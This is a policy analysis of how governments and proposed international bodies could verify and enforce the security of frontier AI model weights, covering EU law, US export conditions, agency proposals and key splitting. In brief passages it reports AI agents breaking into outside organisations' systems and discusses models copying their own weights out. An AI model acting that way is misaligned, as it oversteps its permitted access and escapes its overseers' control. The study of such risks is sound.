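The same visit gives much stronger evidence about SL3, because failures to meet that level are easier to find. Suppose the government starts with a 60 per cent chance that the developer meets SL3, and the team would miss the problem at only 20 per cent of developers that fall short. If the team finds no problem, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. These figures are invented, but the visit would probably be better evidence of protection against criminals than of protection against states.

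A government that suspects the host of staging the visit would be harder to persuade. If it believes that 80 per cent of developers below SL4 could arrange a favourable finding, such a finding raises its estimate of the chance that the developer meets SL4 only from 30 to 33 per cent. A two-week visit is about as short as an AAL-1 audit, the weakest kind on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. An AAL-2 audit would take months and would still depend on the company not actively deceiving its auditors.

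The agency could make the sentence more convincing by choosing the sites itself, returning without notice and sending a second team that had not spoken to the first. Seeing the results of the government's attack tests would help the agency's experts most, but the government has stronger reasons to refuse this than any of the other measures.

A rival state may already have better evidence about Larkfield's security than the agency can offer. If the state's intelligence service has tried hard to break in and failed, the state has good reason to believe the SL4 claim. If the service has succeeded, the state knows the claim is false and has strong reason to keep quiet when the agency publishes its favourable sentence.

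## Enforcing security through European law and conditions on supply

A developer can ignore a reviewer's findings unless doing so has consequences. A foreign authority can impose them if it controls something wanted by the developer or by the operator of the data centre holding its models. The European Union controls access to a market of about 450 million people, and it has made security a legal duty for companies that offer the most powerful models there. The United States controls exports of American uranium and advanced AI chips, and has sometimes made the buyer's security a condition of supply.

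### The duty in European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the developer to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

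"Adequate" could mean many things, so most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the member states accept the Code as a way to show compliance with the Act, but developers may use other methods. Developers can rely on the Code until European bodies publish a formal standard.

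Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on protecting weights. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that did not sign still have to meet Article 55 if their models are on the EU market.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* tells each signatory to set a "Security Goal", a statement of the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. A foreign intelligence service could count as an expected threat actor, but the wording does not mention states. The attackers it names are roughly those that RAND's SL3 should stop.

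The Code's final text does not require SL3 or any other RAND level. It cites RAND's 2024 report as an example of guidance developers can compare their measures against. The third draft seems to have been stricter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a template for company safety frameworks. An older version called for measures "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", and METR (2025) describes that version as based on the third draft. The August 2025 version asks only for robust measures designed to protect against threat actors.

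Without a minimum level, two companies with equally dangerous models can choose to defend against different attackers and both meet their own goals. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the company's current safeguards, although the Code lists insiders without distinguishing sophisticated from ordinary ones. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, could object that a goal is too low to be "adequate" under Article 55, but it would have to argue this case by case.

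The Code is more specific about the measures themselves:

| Purpose | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Keep track of copies | A secure register of every device and location that stores the weights |
| Prevent copying | Access controls, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Protect stored weights | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, and keys held in a dedicated security chip |
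| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory, and protected areas on the chip where appropriate |
| Limit access | Multi-factor authentication, and a check at least every six months of which people and programs have access |
| Slow down a theft | Limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces to the weights |
| Deter insiders | Background checks, training and periodic integrity tests |
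| Stop a model copying itself out | Isolated environments for running the model |

Many of these measures are easy to test. For example, an inspector could pick ten servers and check whether those that hold weights appear in the register. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

The rules on outside review are looser. The Code calls for independent security reviews if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, which the developer judges first. It also calls for frequent attack exercises "as appropriate". A developer that commissions an outside review must send the AI Office any available report, subject to confidentiality agreements. Developers must also report serious breaches, including theft of weights, within five days. This requirement is much firmer than the Paris Call, which sets no deadline.

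A developer need not protect a model that is inferior to one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible in principle, because a thief would gain little. The wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a model that trails an open-weight rival on most tasks but is better at, say, finding software flaws.

### Powers and fines

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the powers it gained on that date. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission usually holds talks with the developer before such an order, and can make the developer's promises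 in those talks binding.

Later amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but did not delay these powers over model developers.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For that developer, the fine alone would financially justify a security measure costing €50 million a year only if skipping it carried more than an 8.3 per cent yearly chance of the maximum fine. Losing European customers could cost far more, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger threat.

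The Commission can also fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. A developer that conceals a weakness therefore risks a penalty even if nobody has stolen anything. An IPPAS-style advisory mission has no comparable power.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to problems that a company leaves out of its answers.

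The European Commission has asked AI developers about their security practices, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. The requests also covered physical infrastructure, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. If a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

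The first round of security questions left out some leading developers because the Commission was already in close contact with them. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems in the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient.

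These incidents concerned what models did rather than who could steal them. But isolation that keeps a model from reaching outside systems can also keep it from sending out its own weights, so some of the answers should help with both problems.

Incident reporting has been less reliable. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. A developer that finds signs of an intruder, but is unsure whether any weights were copied, might use that ambiguity to delay reporting.

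### Limits of European enforcement

The AI Office has better legal tools for examining models than for examining the facilities that hold them. Article 92 lets it request access to a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how developers give this access, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how it protects confidential information. Neither gives the office a right to enter a data centre in Texas and inspect its physical security. To assess physical security, the office relies mainly on documents, including any reports by outside reviewers.

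It also has few people for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter expected the rules for the most powerful models to apply to between five and 15 developers, and wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. If the rules applied to 15 developers, the evaluation unit would have fewer than three people for each, and they also have to assess biological, cyber and other risks.

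The treatment of unreleased models is a larger gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports wider doubts among legal experts about the extent of the Commission's powers.

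Once a model reaches the European market, the Commission could still ask how its developer guarded it before launch. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act that calls for protection, if appropriate, "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code directs signatories to protect unreleased weights. The Commission's case would be weaker for a model that the company uses only internally.

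Even for released models, the information may come late. A signatory does not have to give the AI Office its full report on a model until it launches the model, and may sometimes take another 15 business days. If a developer first uses a model internally for two months, a thief has those two months to steal it before European officials read how the developer protected it.

National security rules create another gap. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Code also lets a developer redact parts of its report if a national security law that applies to it requires this. American officials could use such a law to keep details of a classified attack test from Brussels without the developer breaching the Code.

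European law also applies to developers based outside the EU. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists a duty for them to appoint a representative in the EU. But the Commission's power over a foreign company depends on the company wanting European customers.

### American visits to foreign nuclear sites

The United States has a longer record of attaching security conditions to exports. American law requires countries that receive US nuclear material under cooperation agreements to guarantee that they will protect it. Since 1974, teams from several American agencies have visited foreign sites to check whether the protection meets the IAEA's guidelines.

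The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these visits in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011). It counted 55 visits from 1994 to 2010, or about three a year:

| Result | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Site met IAEA guidelines | 27 | 49% |
| Site did not meet them | 21 | 38% |
| Unknown | 7 | 13% |

Because some results are missing, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 49 to 62 per cent. The agencies chose sites partly for the material held there and for past problems, so the figures do not measure how well protected the average site was. But they show that a government's written guarantee is weak evidence of good security, because all of these countries had promised adequate protection.

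The agreements give American teams no right of entry, so the host country can refuse a visit. Some sites have also resisted advice. In the early 2000s, a team found many problems at a research reactor. The site supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. Managers at another site described a visit as a "tour" after which they received no written recommendations.

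Other hosts made improvements. One team recommended perimeter fences, sensors, video cameras and vehicle barriers, and the country installed them. At one site, GAO staff saw an armed guard and workers building a 12-foot fence after an earlier American visit. These results are more concrete than those the IAEA publishes for its own missions, although GAO does not report how many of the 21 failing sites later passed.

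The United States could get into some sites because their owners wanted more uranium. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a country applied for American highly enriched uranium and a team then visited the site. But this leverage weakens after delivery. The United States can demand the return of material if a country without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, but not because the material is poorly guarded. As of 2011, it had never used this right.

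American agencies also neglected some of the most dangerous material. They aimed to visit every country holding large amounts of weapons-usable US material at least once every five years. GAO found that they had met this goal for two countries and estimated that they had missed it for 21. *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (ExchangeMonitor, 2015) reports a later review's finding that, for over 20 years, teams had not visited 11 sites holding more than 3,500 kilograms of US highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department blamed technical concerns and political obstacles, including access.

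The United States also did not know exactly where its nuclear exports were. In 1993, agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of exported highly enriched uranium. In 2011, GAO recommended an inventory of American plutonium overseas, but according to a later GAO review, the agencies rejected it as impractical and unwarranted.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to apply export conditions to AI on a much larger scale. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, some model weights.

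The weight controls covered only closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight models. Exporters generally needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies could send them to most destinations without one if they met security conditions.

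The chip controls divided countries into three groups. The 18 allies had largely free access. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced near-total bans. Most other countries each faced a limit equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, but a data-centre operator could exceed it with special approval. An approved company from one of these countries could acquire up to about 320,000 chips over two years.

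To get the approval, operators had to accept security requirements covering their computer systems, buildings, staff and supply chains, and report to the Commerce Department. The requirements included controls based on the strictest level that the American government sets for unclassified cloud services. The rule built on an existing programme for trusted foreign buyers that lets American officials review sites in person, which the nuclear agreements do not allow.

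A data centre in Brazil that wanted 100,000 chips would therefore have had to improve its defences first. This could have worked well against the weakest-holder problem, because operators would have paid for their own improvements and the United States would not have needed a treaty. It would also have given one government power over data centres in more than a hundred countries that had no say in the rules.

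The rule placed few requirements on the developers themselves. A company that kept its weights in California was not exporting them, so it needed no licence and faced no security conditions. A foreign data centre with a copy of an American model might have had to meet stricter requirements than the company that trained it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. The department therefore never tested most of the scheme, and there is no evidence about whether operators would have met the conditions or how strictly officials would have checked.

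### Security terms in later chip deals

The American government still attaches conditions to chip exports, but mostly deal by deal. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to keep American technology from reaching others. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department required "rigorous security and reporting" but did not specify the measures in its announcement.

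Chip sales to China have faced security conditions too. In January 2026 the department said it would consider individual applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips there. Chinese buyers had to show that they had sufficient security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips.

Conditions on chip supply mainly aim to stop people smuggling the chips or renting them to forbidden customers, which overlaps only partly with protecting weights. A guarded building and a list of approved users help with both. But an operator could account for every chip and still let a hacker copy a model through a badly configured server.

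An executive order of July 2025 came closer to addressing theft. It created a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages of chips, models and applications, and called for each package to include measures to secure the models. The order did not set a common level of protection, but the government could use the programme to require one wherever American companies install their weights abroad.

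Chips may give a supplier more lasting influence than uranium does. A research reactor can run for years on one delivery, but a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. Each order gives the supplier another chance to ask for an inspection. This influence would shrink if buyers could get comparable chips from China, and a government eager to make a sale may be reluctant to inspect thoroughly.

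### Who is bound and who checks

| Arrangement | Who must comply | Who checks | Penalty | Does anyone examine the supplier's own security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of powerful models on the EU market | The AI Office, mainly through documents | Fines, or restriction or recall of the model | Yes, because the developer is the supplier |
| US nuclear exports | Countries that receive US material | American teams, if the host agrees | Possible refusal of further exports | No |
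| AI Diffusion Rule, before its withdrawal | Exporters of some weights, and foreign data centres seeking many chips | The Commerce Department | Loss of approval, and export-control penalties | No, if the weights stayed at home |
| Later US chip deals | Individual buyers | The Commerce Department | Loss of the licence or of later sales | No |

The American arrangements protect technology after it leaves the country. Model weights are probably in greater danger inside the United States, because leading American developers train their best models there and hold unreleased versions that no foreign customer has. Even a perfect inspection of a data centre in Abu Dhabi would not show a foreign government how well those developers guard against theft at home.

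Other governments could try to use supply conditions in return. American AI depends on foreign suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could in theory ask for evidence that American developers protect their weights before it approves sales of these machines. It is unlikely to do so alone, since the United States could retaliate. Most of the machines also go to chipmakers in Asia, which do not control how AI companies guard their weights.

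European law is therefore the most useful of these approaches for reaching developers, although it relies on paperwork. It already binds American companies without a treaty or their government's consent. The Commission could strengthen it by adding a minimum class of attacker to the Code, or to the later European standard, and by requiring a security test by a team the developer does not choose. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Even under a stricter Code, a developer could keep its most dangerous model out of Europe, and the AI Office would then have little power over how the company guarded it.

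## What proposed AI agencies would do about weight security

A developer might avoid European regulation by keeping its best model out of Europe, but it would find it harder to avoid an agency that every major country had joined. Researchers have proposed several such agencies since 2023, mainly to prevent unsafe models and secret training runs, so the proposals have only short provisions on theft.

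Several of the proposals are modeled on the IAEA, but governments have refused to let the IAEA test security at nuclear sites. An AI agency would need a similar power over companies to test how well they guard their weights.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO mainly audits governments rather than airports. It would work with national regulators to write standards for developers, data centres and the regulators themselves. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the standards in law and show that it could enforce them.

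The proposal outlines three kinds of national licence, each with a security condition:

- For a model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold), the regulator would require measures against unauthorised copying of the weights and code.
- A developer that trains such models would have to show that its systems are secure.
- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need "robust cybersecurity measures" to protect frontier models.

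These conditions cover the main places where a thief might find weights, including data centres run by other companies. But they do not specify which attackers the defences should stop, so two countries could earn the same certificate with very different levels of protection. The organisation could fix this by specifying in its standards the minimum class of attacker that defences must be able to stop.

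National regulators would penalize companies or revoke their licences. Other countries would pressure governments by refusing to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps by refusing to sell those countries advanced chips. Import limits would have little effect on a developer that uses its best model only internally, but chip limits could still hurt it.

Sanctions often fail because each government hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade limits a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. But if one large market left, it could lead others to leave too. If the United States left, for example, its trading partners would have to choose between their certificates and American AI.

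Trager and colleagues find some encouragement in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much this has reduced money laundering. Certifying AI regulators could have the same weakness, because many countries could pass good security laws without anyone knowing whether weights had become harder to steal.

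The scheme also leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, a gap much like the nuclear Convention's military exemption.

### Monitoring companies and data centres

An agency could also examine companies directly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that national rules first require developers to tell their government how they protect their weights. Governments would tighten the rules as models became more capable, perhaps using RAND's security levels, and their intelligence services would help companies reach SL4 and SL5. An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent and monitor compliance.

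The agency would begin by reviewing paperwork to check whether companies had provided the level of security they promised for models above a certain level of capability. Later it might monitor chips remotely and try out data centre inspections. Governments would probably accept these gradual steps more readily than immediate inspections, but in the early years a company could pass the checks by promising very little.

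Belfield proposes backing the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. The United States has attached similar conditions to chip exports, but under the agreement many countries would apply them together. The agreement would put little pressure on a country that could make its own advanced chips.

Belfield compares the proposed monitoring with IAEA checks on "the safety and security of facilities like nuclear power plants". The comparison overstates the IAEA's role in security, because the agency reviews guards and alarms only by invitation. Its safeguards record is good evidence that states will let inspectors take inventory, but weak evidence that they will let inspectors look for security flaws.

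In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, describes a more hands-on role for inspectors. They would know where the largest data centres are and visit them to check that no chips are missing and that nobody is sneaking weights out on thumb drives. They would also audit the AI systems there against minimum safety and security standards, which governments would have to negotiate.

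A thief could realistically carry model weights out on a thumb drive. A two-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size would fit on a 512-gigabyte drive small enough to hide in a shoe. Guards can search people at the door every day, but visiting inspectors can only check that the guards do it properly. These searches would not catch a copy sent out over the network, so the inspectors would also need to examine the computers.

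Brundage thinks an agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but that tracking the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. This is a serious limit for weight security because a frontier model needs an enormous data centre for training, but a copy of the finished model can be stored in a small one. A thief will prefer whichever data centre is worse protected.

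### Compulsory audits by private firms

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and makes its own recommendations for a treaty. The treaty would require security audits of every developer that trains models using more than a set amount of computation. Ideally, it would cover both civilian models and military ones, which Trager and colleagues leave out.

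National AI safety institutes would test the models, but accredited private firms could audit security. Scholefield and colleagues, following a study of other high-risk industries, reason that security audits are well established and less likely than model tests to require sensitive information. This is plausible for SL1 and SL2 but much less so for SL4, where few private auditors have the necessary expertise and audit findings would be highly sensitive.

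States would be responsible for enforcement, including pausing a model's development if necessary. The recommendations also include site inspections by an international body, because governments might trust its findings more than each other's. But those inspections would mainly verify how developers use their chips.

### Security under a halt to training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification.

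Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. They would mainly check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones, but their presence could also make it harder to smuggle out weights.

The limit of 16 chips would not stop a thief from using a stolen model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, at 80 gigabytes each. A two-terabyte model would not fit, but a version compressed to 500 gigabytes would. The thief could run it slowly for a few users without breaking the limit, which might be enough to plan a cyberattack.

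A halt could also keep stolen weights valuable for longer. At present, a thief's lead usually lasts only until an open-weight model catches up. If governments stopped the training of stronger models for decades, the world's best closed model at the start of the halt might remain the best, and its weights would need protection throughout. But developers would also stop producing new and more dangerous models to steal.

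*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the structure of such an agency in detail. A majority of its 15-member council could approve an inspection of a suspected violation, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto. The agency's secretariat would start with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research, among others, but none for protecting weights, though the agency's director could add one later.

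### Who would set, review and enforce

| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who reviews | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The agency, with national regulators | National regulators review companies; the agency reviews countries | National regulators, backed by other countries' trade limits |
| Belfield | National governments, with the agency harmonising their rules | The agency, at first from documents | National governments, backed by limits on chip imports |
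| Scholefield and colleagues | A treaty requires the audits but leaves the detailed security standard open | Possibly accredited private firms | Member states |
| Brundage | Governments, by negotiation | The agency's inspectors | Left to governments |
| Scher and colleagues | The coalition, mainly for training and research | Inspectors and national intelligence services | Coalition members, through sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |

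All five proposals leave penalties to states. They differ most on the agency's role in review, which ranges from assessing national regulators to watching the chips in person. Agency staff with closer access to the weights can verify more, but they could also do more to help someone steal them.

### The agency as a target

An agency can leak secrets through its staff or its records. Trager and colleagues point out that employees might learn a developer's secrets through their work or by accident, and that a spy could copy the agency's files on site or by hacking. They add that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. A state could do the same with an AI agency by placing a loyal scientist there.

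The risk of a leak grows with each person who can read a sensitive file. Suppose each reader of a report on a developer's weaknesses has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of leaking it, through bribery, carelessness or a hacked laptop. With 20 readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 per cent. With four readers, it is about 2 per cent. A leaked report could save a thief months of searching for a way to steal the model.

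Trager and colleagues rely mainly on keeping secrets away from the agency. National regulators would deal with the companies and act as a "firewall", passing on only what the agency needed to judge the country. Trager and colleagues think secrets would probably spread if an international body examined the most advanced developers itself.

Some countries, however, would ask the agency to monitor companies for them because they lacked the staff or because their computer systems were too insecure to hold the data. The agency would then hold sensitive files from several countries in one place. This might still be safer than leaving the files with a badly protected regulator if the agency's security was good, though the theft of ICAO's job applications suggests that it might not be.

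Trager and colleagues look to the IAEA as a model for handling the secrets that the agency does need. After the 1991 Gulf War, when secret nuclear sites came to light in Iraq, the IAEA had staff sign secrecy agreements, limited how many people could read national intelligence, punished leaks and improved its physical and computer security. Governments could also brief the director general and a few chosen officials in private. A study that Trager and colleagues cite found that these measures encouraged governments to share more.

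A government could also recommend a rule without explaining why. For example, if its spies found a flaw in a network device, it might keep the discovery secret and propose only that developers stop using the device. Other governments would then have to decide whether to trust the recommendation. Trager and colleagues expect such methods to ease the problem without solving it.

Inspectors inside a data centre create a different risk because they are physically close to the weights. Hosts can reduce this risk by supervising inspectors and letting them read documents only on site, as under managed access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features on chips will eventually allow fewer inspections. Until then, they accept that verification may leak sensitive information and consider that risk justified to prevent a catastrophe, though a government less worried about superintelligence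 may disagree.

### A joint laboratory

Under some proposals, an international body would go beyond inspection and train the most powerful models itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe several, of which the best known is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Under one version of the plan, MAGIC would be the only place allowed to train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. Another treaty proposal would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models using more than 10²³ operations. Because such a laboratory would train the models itself, it would hold their weights.

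Concentrating frontier AI development in one joint laboratory could reduce the risk of theft. If five developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing their weights, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 4.9 per cent a year. A joint laboratory would do better if its own risk were lower than that. It could also afford isolated buildings and thorough vetting that a single company might not pay for.

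A joint laboratory could easily be less secure than a good company. Its staff would come from many countries, some of which would want the weights for themselves, and no single government could vet them all. Every intelligence service would know where the weights were kept. A thief would get the best model in the world, whereas a thief who broke into one of five companies might get a weaker one.

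Member countries would also want to use the models. If the laboratory sent each of them a copy, the number of holders would rise again and much of the benefit would disappear. The laboratory could instead run the models and let members send questions, but members would depend on it for an important service, and the host country could cut them off in a crisis.

An allied laboratory would avoid some of these problems. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could move frontier training into a shared project with extensive security controls. The members could vet staff to similar standards and already share some secrets. China would stay outside and might well build a rival laboratory, in which case there would be at least two sites from which weights could be stolen.

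Unlike several earlier plans, the proposal by Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from the treaty's rules. This matters for security because an agency that both set the rules and held the weights would otherwise judge its own defences, and it would have the same reason as any company to hide a weakness. It would need an outside auditor, although that auditor would be one more person who knew where the flaws were.

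### Splitting the key among states

Governments could share control of a model without fully trusting one another by encrypting its weights and dividing the decryption key. The SL5 Standard already allows a company to divide a key between two employees. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 would let any three of five states, for example, recover the key together.

The method hides the key, *K*, in a curve:

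*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* + *bx*²

A trusted machine chooses *a* and *b* at random, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, and then erases them. The first state receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(5). Any three points determine the curve, so three states together can work out the key, *f*(0). Two states learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve through their two points.

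Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance of stealing what any one state holds, independently of the others. The choice of arrangement then makes a large difference:

| Arrangement | Chance that the thief gets the key | States needed to block its use |
|---|---|---|
| One state holds the key | 10% | 1 |
| Five states each hold a full copy | 41% | 5 |
| Any three of five shares are enough | 0.9% | 3 |
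| All five shares are necessary | 0.001% | 1 |

Requiring more key shares to decrypt the weights makes theft harder but gives each state more power to block legitimate use. If any three of five states' shares were enough, three allies could decrypt the weights without consulting the other two. China would be unlikely to accept that if the three were the United States, Britain and Japan. China and the United States would each want a rule requiring its own share, which would give each a veto.

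Splitting the key protects only the encrypted file. To run the model, a machine has to decrypt the weights into its memory, and a hacker who controls that machine can try to take them without the key. Special chips can make this harder, but their protection may not hold against a state that has physical possession of the machine. The developer may also have kept a copy from before the file was encrypted, and no one can prove that every copy has been deleted.

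A split key would therefore suit a model that nobody needed to run for now, such as one that governments had agreed was too dangerous to use. It would add much less protection to a model with millions of daily users.

### Objections to an IAEA for AI

The nuclear comparison has had critics from the start, including Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, who wrote about it for the London think tank Chatham House in 2023. Belfield groups the criticism into three objections and answers each.

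One objection is that governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, whereas in 1957 they largely agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that the leading states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models will provide more evidence. Governments may agree more easily on theft by criminals, which worries even those that doubt AI could ever escape human control, but theft by states would remain contentious.

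Critics also object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot count or weigh like uranium. Belfield concedes that this may be true of a trained model, but replies that training one takes huge data centres and vast amounts of electricity, which inspectors can monitor. This reply works for an agency that limits training, but it does not help much with theft, because the trained model is what needs protecting. By monitoring training, the agency would learn where the first copy of the weights was, but not where later copies went.

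Belfield answers the remaining objection, that the IAEA has failed, by arguing that most assessments consider it remarkably successful. Belfield adds that its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and later grew into today's system. Brundage is more cautious, because hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear programme, but other states still bombed it. An AI agency might likewise report correctly that a developer's weights were badly protected but have no way to make the developer's government act.

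Scholefield and colleagues cite other sceptics, who would rather strengthen existing bodies and voluntary agreements than create a new agency, because governments are competing with each other and treaties are slow. Trager and colleagues reply that governments can move quickly when they want to. In 1944, it took 52 governments little more than a month to negotiate the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO. But those governments did not have to agree on security inspections, which ICAO began in 2002.

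Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are also optimistic. They argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. This is easier to believe of testing than of weight security. An auditor can confirm that a company tested a model before release and publish the result, but would find it much harder to confirm that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the model.

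### The November 2026 proposals

The UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister both called for new international arrangements on AI in November 2026. On 23 November, António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments have not yet decided what it will cover. They could include weight security, but the one-year deadline makes general commitments more likely than a detailed standard.

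A week later, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Weight protection could fit under two of those four subjects, though it is not one of them. Governments could require developers to disclose thefts as incidents, and could extend the independent checks to developers' defences. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, but both belong to the G20, so even a modest G20 clause on theft would reach them.
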